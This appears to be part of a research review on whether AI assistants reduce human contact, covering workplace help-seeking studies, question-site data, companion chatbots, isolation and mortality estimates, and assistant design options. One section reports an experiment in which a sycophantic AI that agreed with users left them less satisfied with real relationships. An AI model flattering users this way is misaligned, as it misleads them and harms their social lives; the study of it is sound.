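In an experiment by Chow and colleagues, 248 American knowledge workers gave 2,444 ratings of short imagined scenarios in which they had a presentation due that day. They had worked on it with AI in some scenarios and without AI in others. They rated how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a particular colleague, on a scale from 1 to 5.

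Using AI lowered these ratings by an average of 0.24 points. The size of the drop depended on the task:

| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on a draft | −0.26 | Yes |
| Getting reassurance | −0.17 | No |
| Looking up information | −0.12 | No |

Looking up information was the task workers were already least inclined to ask anyone about, and some preferred to find facts themselves rather than disturb colleagues. Using AI for brainstorming could replace more contact between coworkers. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from coworkers.

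The workers were also more willing to approach a colleague when they had used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see, with ratings 0.31 points higher than after private use. Since the AI scenarios were split about evenly between private and visible use, this implies that help-seeking was about 0.39 points lower with private AI than with no AI, but only about 0.09 points lower with visible AI. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background and see that they had made an effort. It made no significant difference whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it, or whether it had access to the company's documents.

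These ratings measure intentions. Nobody in the experiment had a real deadline or colleague, and a person who would "seek feedback" in a scenario may never do so at work. Each participant also rated scenarios with and without AI, so many could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. The average ratings for the four tasks ranged from 3.62 to 3.97, so people still leaned towards asking. The experiment makes it plausible that AI use causes people to consult colleagues less, but it can't show how many fewer conversations they have.

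Chow and colleagues describe the relationships of junior staff as more vulnerable than those of managers, but they compared the two groups only in the scenarios with AI. Junior staff were less inclined than managers to ask for help in those scenarios, though they might be just as reluctant without AI. The sample also included only 21 managers.

### Students and engineers

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Students said that when they asked their peers a question, the peers often told them to ask ChatGPT. They also described feeling increasingly isolated as the support they had relied on broke down.

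Something similar happened at Anthropic, where one employee disliked how often colleagues responded to a question with "have you asked Claude?" In these cases, the person with the question chose to approach someone, and the other person turned them away. So a student who avoids AI can still lose contact because classmates use it, just as one person's filter can remove encounters for people who don't use a filter.

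Another Anthropic employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the last 20% was crucial and still led to conversations. Claude handled the routine questions and left the difficult ones to people. This may suit an expert tired of interruptions, but it is less good for a new employee, because asking a simple question can be a way to get to know someone. The survey dates from August 2025, and Claude can now answer many harder questions too.

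These interviews show how people can lose contact, but not how often they do.

Some research suggests that AI users also seek contact in other ways. Chow and colleagues cite work linking frequent use of AI at work with loneliness, insomnia and heavier drinking. The same research found that AI use increased people's need for company and that they helped their colleagues more. This fits the theory that loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to relieve it. An employee who asks fewer questions might therefore offer more help, so the number of conversations could fall by less than the number of questions. But when everyone can get help from AI, fewer colleagues may need that employee's help.

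### Question sites

Websites where people ask strangers for help keep a public record of every question, so researchers can compare how many were asked before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The results differ greatly between sites.

At Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, questions became fewer and harder. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Ibrahim and Zaki list earlier estimates of the fall in activity there, including 14% and 25%. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorted 54,600 of the site's questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before the release of generative AI to 6.7% three years later. Even if the total had stayed the same, the number of basic questions would have fallen by about four-fifths. As at Anthropic, people seem to have taken their easy questions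 to AI first.

Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline in posts to advice groups on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. They compared 26 discussion groups where people ask for practical advice, on subjects such as law, money or computers, with 90 hobby groups, such as those for knitting and houseplants. The hobby groups served as a comparison because AI can answer practical questions but can't do much to replace posts such as a photograph of someone's new scarf. In the first six months after the release, posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1% compared with the same months a year earlier, after allowing for the change in the hobby groups. The rise could be due to chance, but a fall of more than 3.4% is unlikely.

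Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Groups for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, lost 18.3% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been losing about 18% a year, so the drop is not clear evidence that people switched to AI. Older trends may also explain some of the declines that other researchers found elsewhere. They explain the change in Stack Overflow's questions less well, because the share of basic questions began to fall faster after generative AI arrived.

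Ibrahim and Zaki used software that detects AI-written text to check whether AI-written posts had replaced those of people who stopped posting on Reddit. By 2024–2025, the share of AI-written posts had risen by only two or three percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups, and the share of AI-written comments had risen no more in the advice groups. However, the detectors had trouble recognising comments by some newer models.

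Six months was also early in ChatGPT's history. By 2024–2025, posts in the advice groups had risen 24% relative to the hobby groups, but by then Google had made a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results, either of which could have changed how many people visited Reddit. The figures make a large late decline unlikely, but they don't show what effect AI had.

Programmers probably switched to AI sooner than others because it is good at code and they can check at once whether an answer works. Someone who wants advice about a landlord may also want to hear from people who have had the same problem. A post on either site is a question to strangers, usually under a made-up name. Losing these exchanges may matter less to users than losing a call to a relative, and a site's records can't show whether people still ask their relatives for advice.

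*Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* (Qi and Zhao, 2026) compared 30,000 messages from conversations with AI and from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. People almost completely dropped polite phrases and softeners such as "maybe" when writing to AI. AI users may be getting less practice at asking a person for a favour. But the two sets of messages came from different people, and some of the difference reflects Stack Exchange's rules, which require users to explain what they have already tried.

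### AI as an adviser or companion

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. People who talked to the agreeable AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with others.

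In another of their experiments, 592 people had a single conversation about a personal problem. Those who talked to the agreeable AI expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). Someone who feels that way has less reason to call a friend, although the longer experiment found no sign that people saw less of each other.

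Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with a clear change in contact and a less certain change in satisfaction. Practical use of AI may mainly affect how often people deal with each other, while agreeable advice may mainly affect how much they enjoy it. This comparison is tentative because one experiment took AI away and the other compared two kinds of AI.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users reported spending less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers measured companion use and human contact in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Using a chatbot may lead people to spend less time with others, but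 people who have just lost a circle of friends may also turn to a chatbot.

In two other studies, researchers also could not decide at random who used a chatbot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a year-long survey of 2,000 adults in which chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people wrote more about loneliness on Reddit after they began discussing their AI companion, Replika, there.

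In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

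Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's kindness. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that being able to give support helps people feel they matter. Students also had less negative moods after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but their loneliness did not change. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell and mood stayed the same. A company that asks users how they feel after a chat could therefore miss an effect on loneliness in either direction.

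This is some of the most direct evidence that contact with a person one did not choose can reduce loneliness. The contact was unusually favourable, though, because the partners had just started at the same university and had both agreed to write every day. They were more like the Hungarian deskmates than strangers in a queue. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% kept in touch with their partner afterwards, while 14% went on chatting with Sam. The researchers point out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. Their experiment also gives no reason to think that chatbots make people lonelier.

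### Which kinds of lost contact researchers have tested

Most of this research is about people who ask AI questions. The other ways in which an assistant can remove an encounter have hardly been studied:

| How the encounter is lost | Evidence from AI users |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | Zhao and colleagues' trial, mixed with other uses; intentions in Chow and colleagues; interviews and counts of online questions |
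| Running an errand | No direct test |
| Screening calls and messages | No direct test |
| Choosing people, places and times | No direct test |
| Writing or holding a conversation | Only as one of many uses in Zhao and colleagues' trial |

Zhao and colleagues' trial removed all uses of ChatGPT at once. They cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up about three-quarters of use. The effects they found probably come mostly from those uses. The trial ended in early July 2026, two months before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, so few participants can have been using an assistant for the kinds of errands those agents now run. Blocking AI websites also did not affect the call screening on participants' phones.

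The experiments on LinkedIn and a dating platform changed whom people met, but they tested recommendations on services that people joined to make contacts. An assistant that picks the café without a queue could have quite different effects. To measure them, a company could turn on such a feature for a random half of its users and ask both halves how many people they spoke to that day.

Researchers have also studied only one side of each encounter. Zhao and colleagues asked participants whether they felt less lonely after turning to relatives for recipes, but not whether the relatives were pleased to be asked. The benefit of those two weeks was larger than the trial could measure if the relatives were pleased, and smaller if the coworkers who had to help with the brainstorming were busy.

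## Isolation, health and the likely size of the harm

A two-week trial of giving up ChatGPT can show whether people feel less lonely, but it is too short to show whether they live longer. Epidemiologists have followed people for years and found that those with little social contact die sooner on average. Using that finding to estimate the harm from AI assistants takes several more steps, most of them uncertain.

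### What the large reviews found

*Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies of 308,849 people, whose average age at the start was 64. Over about seven and a half years, 29% of them died. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving. Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, so the chance of surviving differed by less than 50%. If half the people had strong relationships, about 75% of them would have survived, compared with about 67% of the others.

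The link was strongest, at 91% higher odds, in studies that combined several facts about a person, such as marital status, number of contacts and participation in activities. It was weakest, at 19%, in studies that asked only whether people lived alone, and that figure could be due to chance.

Later reviews separated isolation from loneliness. *Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues, 2015) used 70 studies with about 3.4 million participants. A 2023 synthesis covered 90 studies and 2.2 million adults. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* pooled 86 studies of older adults, and *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* summarises that review's results.

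| Review | Extra risk of death with social isolation | With loneliness | When living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2015 | 29% | 26% | 32% |
| Synthesis of 90 studies, 2023 | 32% | 14% | – |
| *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* | 35% | 14% | 21% |

The reviews did not all use the same measure of risk, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 2023 synthesis gives a figure of 32% for isolation, with a margin of error from 26 to 39%. The 2015 review also gives 32%, but for living alone. Its figure for isolation is 29%, with a much wider margin of 6 to 56%.

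WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) gives the best-known estimate, in which the organisation's Commission on Social Connection links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year, about 1.5% of all deaths worldwide. The estimate covers loneliness rather than isolation, and the years 2014 to 2019, before people used AI assistants. WHO's plain-language summary, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), states in one place that loneliness leads to these deaths and in another only that the two are linked.

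None of these reviews measured chats with cashiers or neighbours. *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical scale, which gave people one point each for living alone, seeing friends or family once a month or less, and having no weekly group activity such as a sports club or a religious group. Two points counted as isolation. A widow who lives alone, has lunch with her daughter on Sundays and goes to church would score one point. An assistant could remove every conversation she has in shops without changing her score.

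Naito, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality*, note that the size of any effect is unclear partly because researchers measure isolation in different ways. Many studies also compare the most isolated people with the least isolated. Løvsletten and Brenn (2024), in *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, divided 17,796 people in Norway into three groups and found that the death rate in the most isolated group was 37% higher for women and 41% higher for men than in the least isolated. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues likewise used the largest contrast when a study reported several levels of isolation. Someone who loses a few conversations a week moves only a small part of the way between these extremes.

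### Whether isolation causes the deaths

Illness can cause both isolation and death, as when a man with a failing heart gives up his choir and dies a year later. In the 2015 review, isolated people had 83% higher odds of dying in unadjusted results, and 29% higher odds after researchers adjusted for factors such as age and health. Those two figures come from partly different studies, but the link also shrank in the 27 studies that reported results both with and without adjustment.

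American patients with recorded loneliness have a higher death rate, but illness could explain the pattern. Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, matched 28,944 patients whose doctors had recorded loneliness or a related problem with similar patients who had no such record. The lonely group's death rate was 52% higher in the first year, but 29% higher over five years. If loneliness gradually damaged people's health, one would expect the gap to grow. Akinyemi and colleagues suggest that the frailest patients died early and left a hardier group. Doctors may also be more likely to notice and record loneliness in patients who are already declining. The researchers excluded patients in palliative care and matched the groups on 12 types of health condition, but not on how severe each condition was. They also counted diagnoses of burn-out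 as loneliness.

The study by Ai and colleagues provides some evidence against this explanation. It followed 489,741 British volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, for a median of 12.5 years. Isolated people had a 28% higher death rate, even after adjustment for smoking, exercise, local poverty and loneliness. Leaving out everyone who died in the first two years made little difference, but a slow disease can keep someone at home for longer than that.

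The isolated volunteers were also poorer and more likely to smoke (16% compared with 9%). Health behaviours statistically accounted for 32 to 59% of the links between isolation and eight outcomes, including death. This is hard to interpret. If smoking makes people lose friends, researchers are right to subtract its effect. But if people smoke more because nobody at home objects, smoking is one of the ways isolation does harm, and subtracting its effect understates that harm.

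*Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026) compares siblings, who share parents and usually much of their upbringing, to try to avoid such problems. The more isolated siblings were more likely to die during the study. Family poverty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but long-term illness may make one sibling both more isolated and more likely to die.

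Both teams also used genetic data. Some gene variants are slightly more common in isolated people, and illness cannot change which variants a person inherited. If isolation causes a disease, people with more of these variants should get it more often. This method, Mendelian randomisation, can mislead when the same variants affect health in some other way, for example by making people more likely to smoke.

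Ai and colleagues found little genetic evidence that isolation causes any of the nine diseases they tested, which included depression, type 2 diabetes and pneumonia. They did not use genetic evidence to test whether isolation causes death. Hilliard and colleagues did, but their estimate was too imprecise to be useful. Hilliard's team also found no consistent evidence that isolation causes heart disease, stroke or diabetes, but they warn that their tests could have missed real effects. The two teams relied largely on the same British database, so their results are not independent.

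Isolation might still kill people without making them ill more often. Ai and colleagues found that isolated people had a 75% higher rate of death from circulatory disease before reaching hospital or on the day they arrived. Living alone was a stronger predictor of death than seldom seeing friends or having no group activities. Someone who has a heart attack alone at home has nobody there to call an ambulance. An AI assistant does not change whether a person lives alone, and it might be able to call the ambulance. To the extent that isolation is deadly for this reason, losing small talk in shops would not add to the risk.

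The evidence about how people feel is stronger. In all three kinds of analysis, Hilliard and colleagues found that isolation lowers happiness and people's sense that life has meaning. They also found that loneliness and depression contribute to each other, so a small loss of contact could get worse over time.

### What trials of loneliness programmes add

Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of isolation, but they can randomly offer them help with loneliness. According to the WHO, cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness have shown strong results in reducing loneliness, while befriending schemes, choirs and better parks are promising but need more good research. Therapy that changes how people think about their relationships can make them less lonely without giving them any more contact, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of contact itself.

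A trial that measured deaths is more relevant. *Effects of Treating Depression and Low Perceived Social Support on Clinical Events After Myocardial Infarction* (Berkman and colleagues, 2003) reports on 2,481 American heart attack patients who were depressed or felt they had little support. Half received cognitive behavioural therapy. Their depression and sense of support improved somewhat more than the other patients' did, but about 24% of each group died or had another heart attack over an average of 29 months.

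The trial doesn't rule out an effect of contact on survival. The improvement in support was modest, and many of the patients took part because of depression rather than isolation. Therapy after a heart attack may also come too late to undo the effects of decades of isolation. Still, researchers have good evidence that isolated people die sooner, but hardly any evidence that relieving isolation prolongs their lives. It seems reasonable to treat the 32% as an upper estimate and to expect the true effect to be smaller.

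### Contact before AI assistants spread

The American Time Use Survey asks people what they did during one day and who was with them. Kannan and Veazie (2023), in *US Trends in Social Isolation, Social Engagement, and Companionship*, used it to track time alone:

| Minutes per day | 2003 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 285 | 309 | 333 |
| Socialising with friends in person | 60 | 34 | 20 |

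ChatGPT did not exist yet, so it had no part in this change. Most of the decline in time with friends came before the pandemic. The survey is a poor guide to incidental contact because it counts someone who shops alone as alone, even if they talk to the cashier.

*Exploring the Social Life of Urban Spaces Through AI* (Salazar-Miranda et al., 2025) compared films of the same streets and squares in Boston, New York and Philadelphia from around 1980 and around 2010. In the later films, people walked 15% faster and were less likely to linger or join others.

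*Behavioral Changes During the COVID-19 Pandemic Decreased Income Diversity of Urban Encounters* (Yabe et al., 2023) used mobile phone location data from Boston, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. By late 2021, people were moving around about as much as before the pandemic, but their encounters were still 15 to 30% less diverse in income. One reason was that they explored fewer new places. The study measured chances to meet rather than conversations, since people whose phones are in the same café may not speak to each other.

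Assistants are therefore arriving after a long decline in contact. An assistant that removed four five-minute conversations a week would cut contact by about three minutes a day, an eighth of the increase in Americans' daily time alone from 2003 to 2019. Anyone comparing contact before and after assistants became common could easily blame assistants for a trend that began decades earlier.

Estimates of how many people are already isolated vary with the definition. *The future of U.S. social prescribing* puts the share at a quarter of American adults. *Perceived age discrimination and social isolation* cites 12.3% for people aged 18 to 80 and about a third for older people. In the British study by Ai and colleagues, the share was 14.5%.

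### What a small rise in isolation would do to mortality

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 people who are not isolated die each year. If isolation raises the death rate by 32%, then 1,320 of every 100,000 isolated people die. With a quarter of the population isolated, the overall rate is 1,080. If isolation rises from 25% to 26%, the overall rate becomes 1,083.2, an increase of about 0.3%. In general:

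- Relative rise in total mortality = *e* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *e* × *p*₁)

Here *e* is the extra mortality that isolation causes, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who are isolated before and after. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.32 × 0.01 / 1.08, or 0.00296. In a country with three million deaths a year, about as many as in the United States, that would mean roughly 8,900 extra deaths a year.

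The disagreement about how many people are isolated hardly affects the answer, because a rise from 12% to 13% also increases mortality by 0.3%. Whether isolation itself causes the higher mortality matters much more. If only half of the 32% is due to isolation, the increase is 0.15%, and if none of it is, there is no increase.

The calculation also assumes that newly isolated people would otherwise die at the same rate as everyone else. If they are mostly in their twenties, a 32% increase in their very low death rate adds few deaths, at least until they grow old. Their isolation would have to last for decades to have the full effect.

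### Why a two-week change in loneliness is not enough

A shortcut would be to start from the trial in which people who gave up AI became 0.10 SD less lonely. About one person in six worldwide is lonely. If loneliness follows a bell curve and using AI makes everyone 0.10 SD lonelier, that share rises from 16.7% to 19.3%. Multiplying that increase by the 14% higher death rate of lonely people gives a rise in total mortality of almost 0.4%, or nearly 11,000 deaths in a country with three million deaths a year.

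That number looks precise but has little support. The calculation divides people into lonely and not lonely, so it assigns the whole extra risk to someone who barely crosses the line. If the risk instead rises steadily with loneliness, the same trial result implies an increase of about 0.7%, nearly twice as much.

Both versions also assume that the change lasts. WHO points out that everyone feels lonely sometimes, such as after a breakup, and that loneliness mainly threatens health when it persists. The trial covered only a few weeks, while the mortality studies compared people who may have been lonely for years. The trial's participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, whereas most deaths occur among people past working age.

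Finally, the 14% is the difference in death rates between lonely people and others, not the effect of making someone lonelier. Illness can make people lonely as well as more likely to die. The trial provides evidence that AI affects loneliness, but not that loneliness raises the risk of death.

### Low, middle and high cases

A more transparent estimate starts with contact rather than loneliness. The average number of human encounters lost per adult each week is the share of adults who use assistants for everyday tasks, times the number of encounters each user loses per week, times the share of that loss that other contact does not replace. Estimating deaths from this also requires knowing how many people become isolated for each encounter lost and how much isolation raises mortality.

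Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI assistants. The values below are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range. They are for a country with three million deaths a year and 270 million adults, a quarter of them already isolated. The last column shows how the middle result changes when only one assumption moves from its low value to its high value.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Extra deaths if only this changes |
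|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use assistants this way | 30% | 50% | 80% | 280 to 740 |
| Encounters lost per user per week | 1 | 4 | 10 | 120 to 1,150 |
| Share of the loss not made up | 25% | 50% | 75% | 230 to 690 |
| Rise in isolation per weekly encounter lost (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90 to 2,300 |
| Extra mortality that isolation causes | 8% | 16% | 32% | 240 to 890 |
| **Extra deaths a year** | **4** | **460** | **27,000** | |

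In the middle case, half of adults lose four encounters a week and make up for two of them, an average net loss of one per adult each week. Isolation then rises from 25% to 25.1%. If isolation raises mortality by 16%, total mortality rises by about 0.015%, or 460 deaths, which is too small a change for any health survey to detect.

The high case is more than 7,000 times as large as the low one because small disagreements about each assumption multiply together. The high case requires every assumption to be pessimistic at once. Isolation would have to rise by three percentage points, and the link between isolation and death would have to be entirely causal.

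The fourth assumption affects the result most and has the weakest evidence. Under its middle value, if 1,000 people each permanently lose one encounter a week, one more of them ends up isolated. In the low case it takes 5,000 people, and in the high case 200. Since isolation scales count housemates, visits and group activities, a lost chat can raise someone's score only indirectly. A woman who stops chatting with other parents at the school gate might have no friend to visit a few years later, or she might have made friends at work. No study has followed people long enough to show how often each happens.

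The number of lost encounters has the second-largest effect on the estimate, and researchers could measure it far more easily, by counting the conversations of people with and without an assistant. The share of lost contact that users make up elsewhere could exceed 100% if they spend enough of the time they save with friends, making the estimated harm negative. The deactivation trial suggests this does not happen on average, though it did not test agents that run errands.

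### Jobs, partners and time saved

Losing encounters could also leave people with fewer acquaintances and job leads. In the middle case, adults together lose about 14 billion encounters a year. If one in 250 would have led to a lasting acquaintance, as in the earlier invented example, the average adult makes one fewer acquaintance every five years. If one in 1,000 of those acquaintances would have led to a new job, a lower rate than for the most useful connections in LinkedIn's experiments, the encounters lost each year would have led to about 56,000 job moves. But Americans start about 60 million jobs a year, and most people who missed a lead would find work some other way.

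In the earlier example, assistants prevented 3% of couples from forming and left 0.3% of the people involved without a partner. In a country with two million weddings a year, that 0.3% would be about 12,000 people. The others affected would marry someone else.

These figures should not be added to the deaths. A death, a job found three months later and a different husband have no common unit, and any conversion between them would be another guess. The figures also overlap with the health estimate. In the 2010 review by Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, married people had 33% higher odds of survival than others, so the health estimate may already include the effect of a marriage that never happens.

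The time that assistants save should be weighed against these losses. If each user saves one hour a week, the 135 million users in the middle case save about seven billion hours a year, or 15 million hours for every extra death. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 2,600 years of waking life per death, far more than the time lost if each early death shortens a life by ten years.

An hour saved is worth only the difference between waiting on hold and whatever the user does instead, which may be more work. If that difference is worth a tenth as much as an extra hour of life, the saving still comes to 260 years per death in the middle case. In the high case it is only about seven years per death, and the harm to health would outweigh the benefit.

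Users also avoid unpleasant contact, including the harassment that makes some people cautious about strangers. For someone who regularly faces harassment, this benefit could be worth more than the time saved. Users also lose conversations they would have enjoyed. If two lost chats a week would each have given five minutes of mild pleasure, losing them offsets a small part of the benefit of the hour saved. The immediate effect on the average user is therefore probably positive unless assistants remove far more contact than the middle case assumes, although a minority could still have large losses.

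### Who would lose most

A mother who lives with her family and works in an office might have 60 conversations a week. If her assistant removes four, she loses 7% of them. A retired man who lives alone might have ten, mostly with a pharmacist, a bus driver and people in shops, so losing four would remove 40%. He also has fewer people who could make up for the loss, and living alone already gives him one of the two points needed to count as isolated in the British study.

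People like him are the most likely to suffer serious harm. This fits the diary study in which brief exchanges seemed to matter most on days when friends and family were less attentive. Among the American patients studied by Akinyemi and colleagues, recorded loneliness was also associated with a larger increase in first-year mortality for men (85%) than for women (35%), although the reasons are unclear.

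A person's vulnerability depends on how much of their contact comes from errands that an assistant would take over, and whether they have other ways to meet people. Living alone does not by itself make someone vulnerable. A woman who lives alone but has a close group of friends and a weekly choir loses little when her groceries are delivered. A housebound man may gain, because an assistant can arrange a visit or help him keep in touch with relatives. WHO notes that digital technology can be especially helpful to people with disabilities that restrict their movement.

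Older people have higher death rates, so the same percentage increase in risk causes more deaths among them. But Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that isolation, loneliness and living alone predicted death more strongly in studies whose participants were under 65 on average. Younger adults also use assistants more readily and have more years ahead of them without the friends they might have made. Each missed introduction matters most to someone who has just moved to a new town, even if their health shows no effect for years.

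Some of the people most at risk may not use an assistant. A retired man might still walk to the pharmacy every month, but most of the other customers now have their prescriptions delivered and the shop has cut its staff. He would lose social contact without saving any time.

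## How unplanned contact could be preserved

No setting can help the retired man at the pharmacy, because he does not use an assistant. The customers he used to chat with could help by collecting their own prescriptions now and then, and the pharmacy could help by keeping enough staff at the counter. Changing a shop or a street affects everyone who goes there, whereas changing an assistant mainly affects its users. Few of these measures have been tested in real encounters, so the evidence for most of them comes from related experiments.

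### Asking about longer-term aims

An assistant usually acts on the latest request, but it could also ask, during setup and perhaps twice a year afterwards, what the user would like to be different in a year. A parent who has just moved to a new town might want to get to know a few other families. When the parent later asks for help finding a kindergarten, the assistant can fill in the forms and offer to arrange a visit when other parents are there.

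The answer to such a question is still a stated preference. People who underrate strangers may not think to ask to meet more of them, and others may say they want new friends but do little to make them. The answer therefore justifies making an offer but not overriding an instruction. An assistant that only makes offers is hardly paternalistic, since the user named the aim and can decline, but it would be if it kept asking until the user gave in.

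Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Futuring Social Assemblages* that the underlying problem is that designers put a user's immediate experience first. They worked with 24 graduate students on an online computing degree, drew 15 storyboards of AI products for social life, and interviewed 18 of the students about them. The students feared that such products would deepen the isolation they were meant to relieve. Wang and colleagues want designers to consider the other people involved, and to challenge users as well as please them. Because the products were fictional, the study shows what worried the students but not whether a question about aims would change how anyone spends their week.

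A company could test this by asking a random half of its users the question. Six months later, it would compare how much contact the two halves had with people and how satisfied they were with their social lives, and count how many users had turned the questions off. Answering takes users a few minutes and gives the company intimate information, such as an admission of loneliness, that they may not want an advertiser to have.

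### An allowance for uncertain encounters

A user could also let the assistant make a few exceptions to its filter. Suppose it rejects 20 encounters a week, such as calls from unknown numbers, and the user allows 10% of them through. The assistant then picks two a week at random and asks the user for a quick rating afterwards. Random selection matters because an assistant that let through only the most promising rejects would learn nothing about the rest.

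After six months, the user has rated 52 encounters. If the ratings vary about as much as the London commuters' did, with a standard deviation of about one point, the average is accurate to within about 0.3 points, which is enough to show whether the filter underrates these encounters by half a point. A thousand users would produce 52,000 ratings, enough to judge different kinds of caller separately. If one encounter in 1,000 led to a large gain, about 52 of the 52,000 would, though many of the gains would appear only years later.

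The user bears the burden of the extra conversations, some of which will be sales pitches. For some people the harm could be much worse. The woman in the earlier example is followed home by a man after one conversation in twenty, so two extra conversations a week would lead to about five such incidents a year. The allowance should therefore start at zero and never apply to people the user has blocked.

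The assistant also has to learn how each encounter went. It could listen in, but the other person has not agreed to that. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with AI-written messages, whose recipients have little knowledge of the system or control over it. A one-tap rating of the kind of encounter, stored on the user's phone, would reveal much less than a recording. The company would need only the totals to pool results.

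The closest experiment is the dating platform's test of looser criteria, but its users had joined to meet someone. A fair test of an allowance would randomly assign willing users zero, one or three extra encounters a week and compare how they rated their whole week. Ratings of the encounters alone would miss annoyances such as being interrupted during dinner.

### One lunch order, three designs

Carla, the invented office administrator, tells her assistant to order lunch. She works 220 days a year, and the numbers below are illustrative.

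| Design | What the assistant does | Result over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the order | Has a sandwich delivered to her desk | No time lost, and a few words with couriers |
| Asks about aims | Knows that she wants to get to know the accounts team, and asks every Thursday whether she would rather join them in the canteen | 44 questions. If she accepts one in four, 11 lunches with colleagues |
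| Has an allowance | On one day in five, chosen by lot, offers to have the sandwich ready at a café | 44 offers. If she accepts half, 22 walks of 15 minutes, or 5.5 hours |

Carla gets her sandwich on any day she declines. The canteen lunches are more likely to lead to a friendship, but the assistant has to know when the accounts team eats. If it finds out from their calendars, her colleagues lose some privacy for the sake of her social life. It could instead tell her when the canteen is busiest.

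The choice of café also matters. An assistant designed to favor novelty might send Carla to 22 different cafés, where she would exchange a few words with people she never sees again. If it always chose the same café, she might come to know the person behind the counter. The experiments with shared desks and work partners suggest that repeated contact is better for forming ties. An assistant meant to preserve weak ties should therefore usually protect routines, such as a monthly visit to the same pharmacist, before it looks for new contacts.

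### Suggesting a person to ask

When Carla asks how long to soak beans for soup, the assistant could answer and then mention that her aunt makes the same soup. This would require information about the aunt, perhaps from an earlier conversation. The assistant should answer first, because withholding the answer would put an obstacle in Carla's way instead of offering her a suggestion.

In the experiments on old friends, encouragement alone did little, but practice helped. A suggestion might therefore work better when it leads to an easy first step, such as sending the aunt a photograph of the soup. In the trial in which people gave up AI, some asked relatives for recipes, but they had no chatbot to ask instead.

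When an assistant suggests calling an aunt, she may be delighted or busy, and an office's obvious spreadsheet expert might get the same question from ten people a day. An office-wide assistant could spread its suggestions among several people or let the expert opt out. Researchers could test the suggestions fairly by counting the calls users made and asking the people who received them whether they were glad.

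Companies have mixed incentives to build assistants that suggest contact with other people. A company that earns money from advertising loses some of it whenever a user closes the app to phone a relative. One that charges a flat monthly fee saves a little computing, but it may lose subscribers who find the suggestions tiresome. On a test of everyday tasks such as OpenAI's LifeVal, suggesting that the user do part of a chore could easily count as a failure.

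### Letting colleagues see AI use

At work, an assistant could answer in a channel the whole team can read. A colleague who sees a question about last year's budget can add what the AI did not know, and the person asking has an easy way to start a conversation. In Chow and colleagues' imagined scenarios, this kind of visibility removed most of the drop in people's willingness to ask a colleague.

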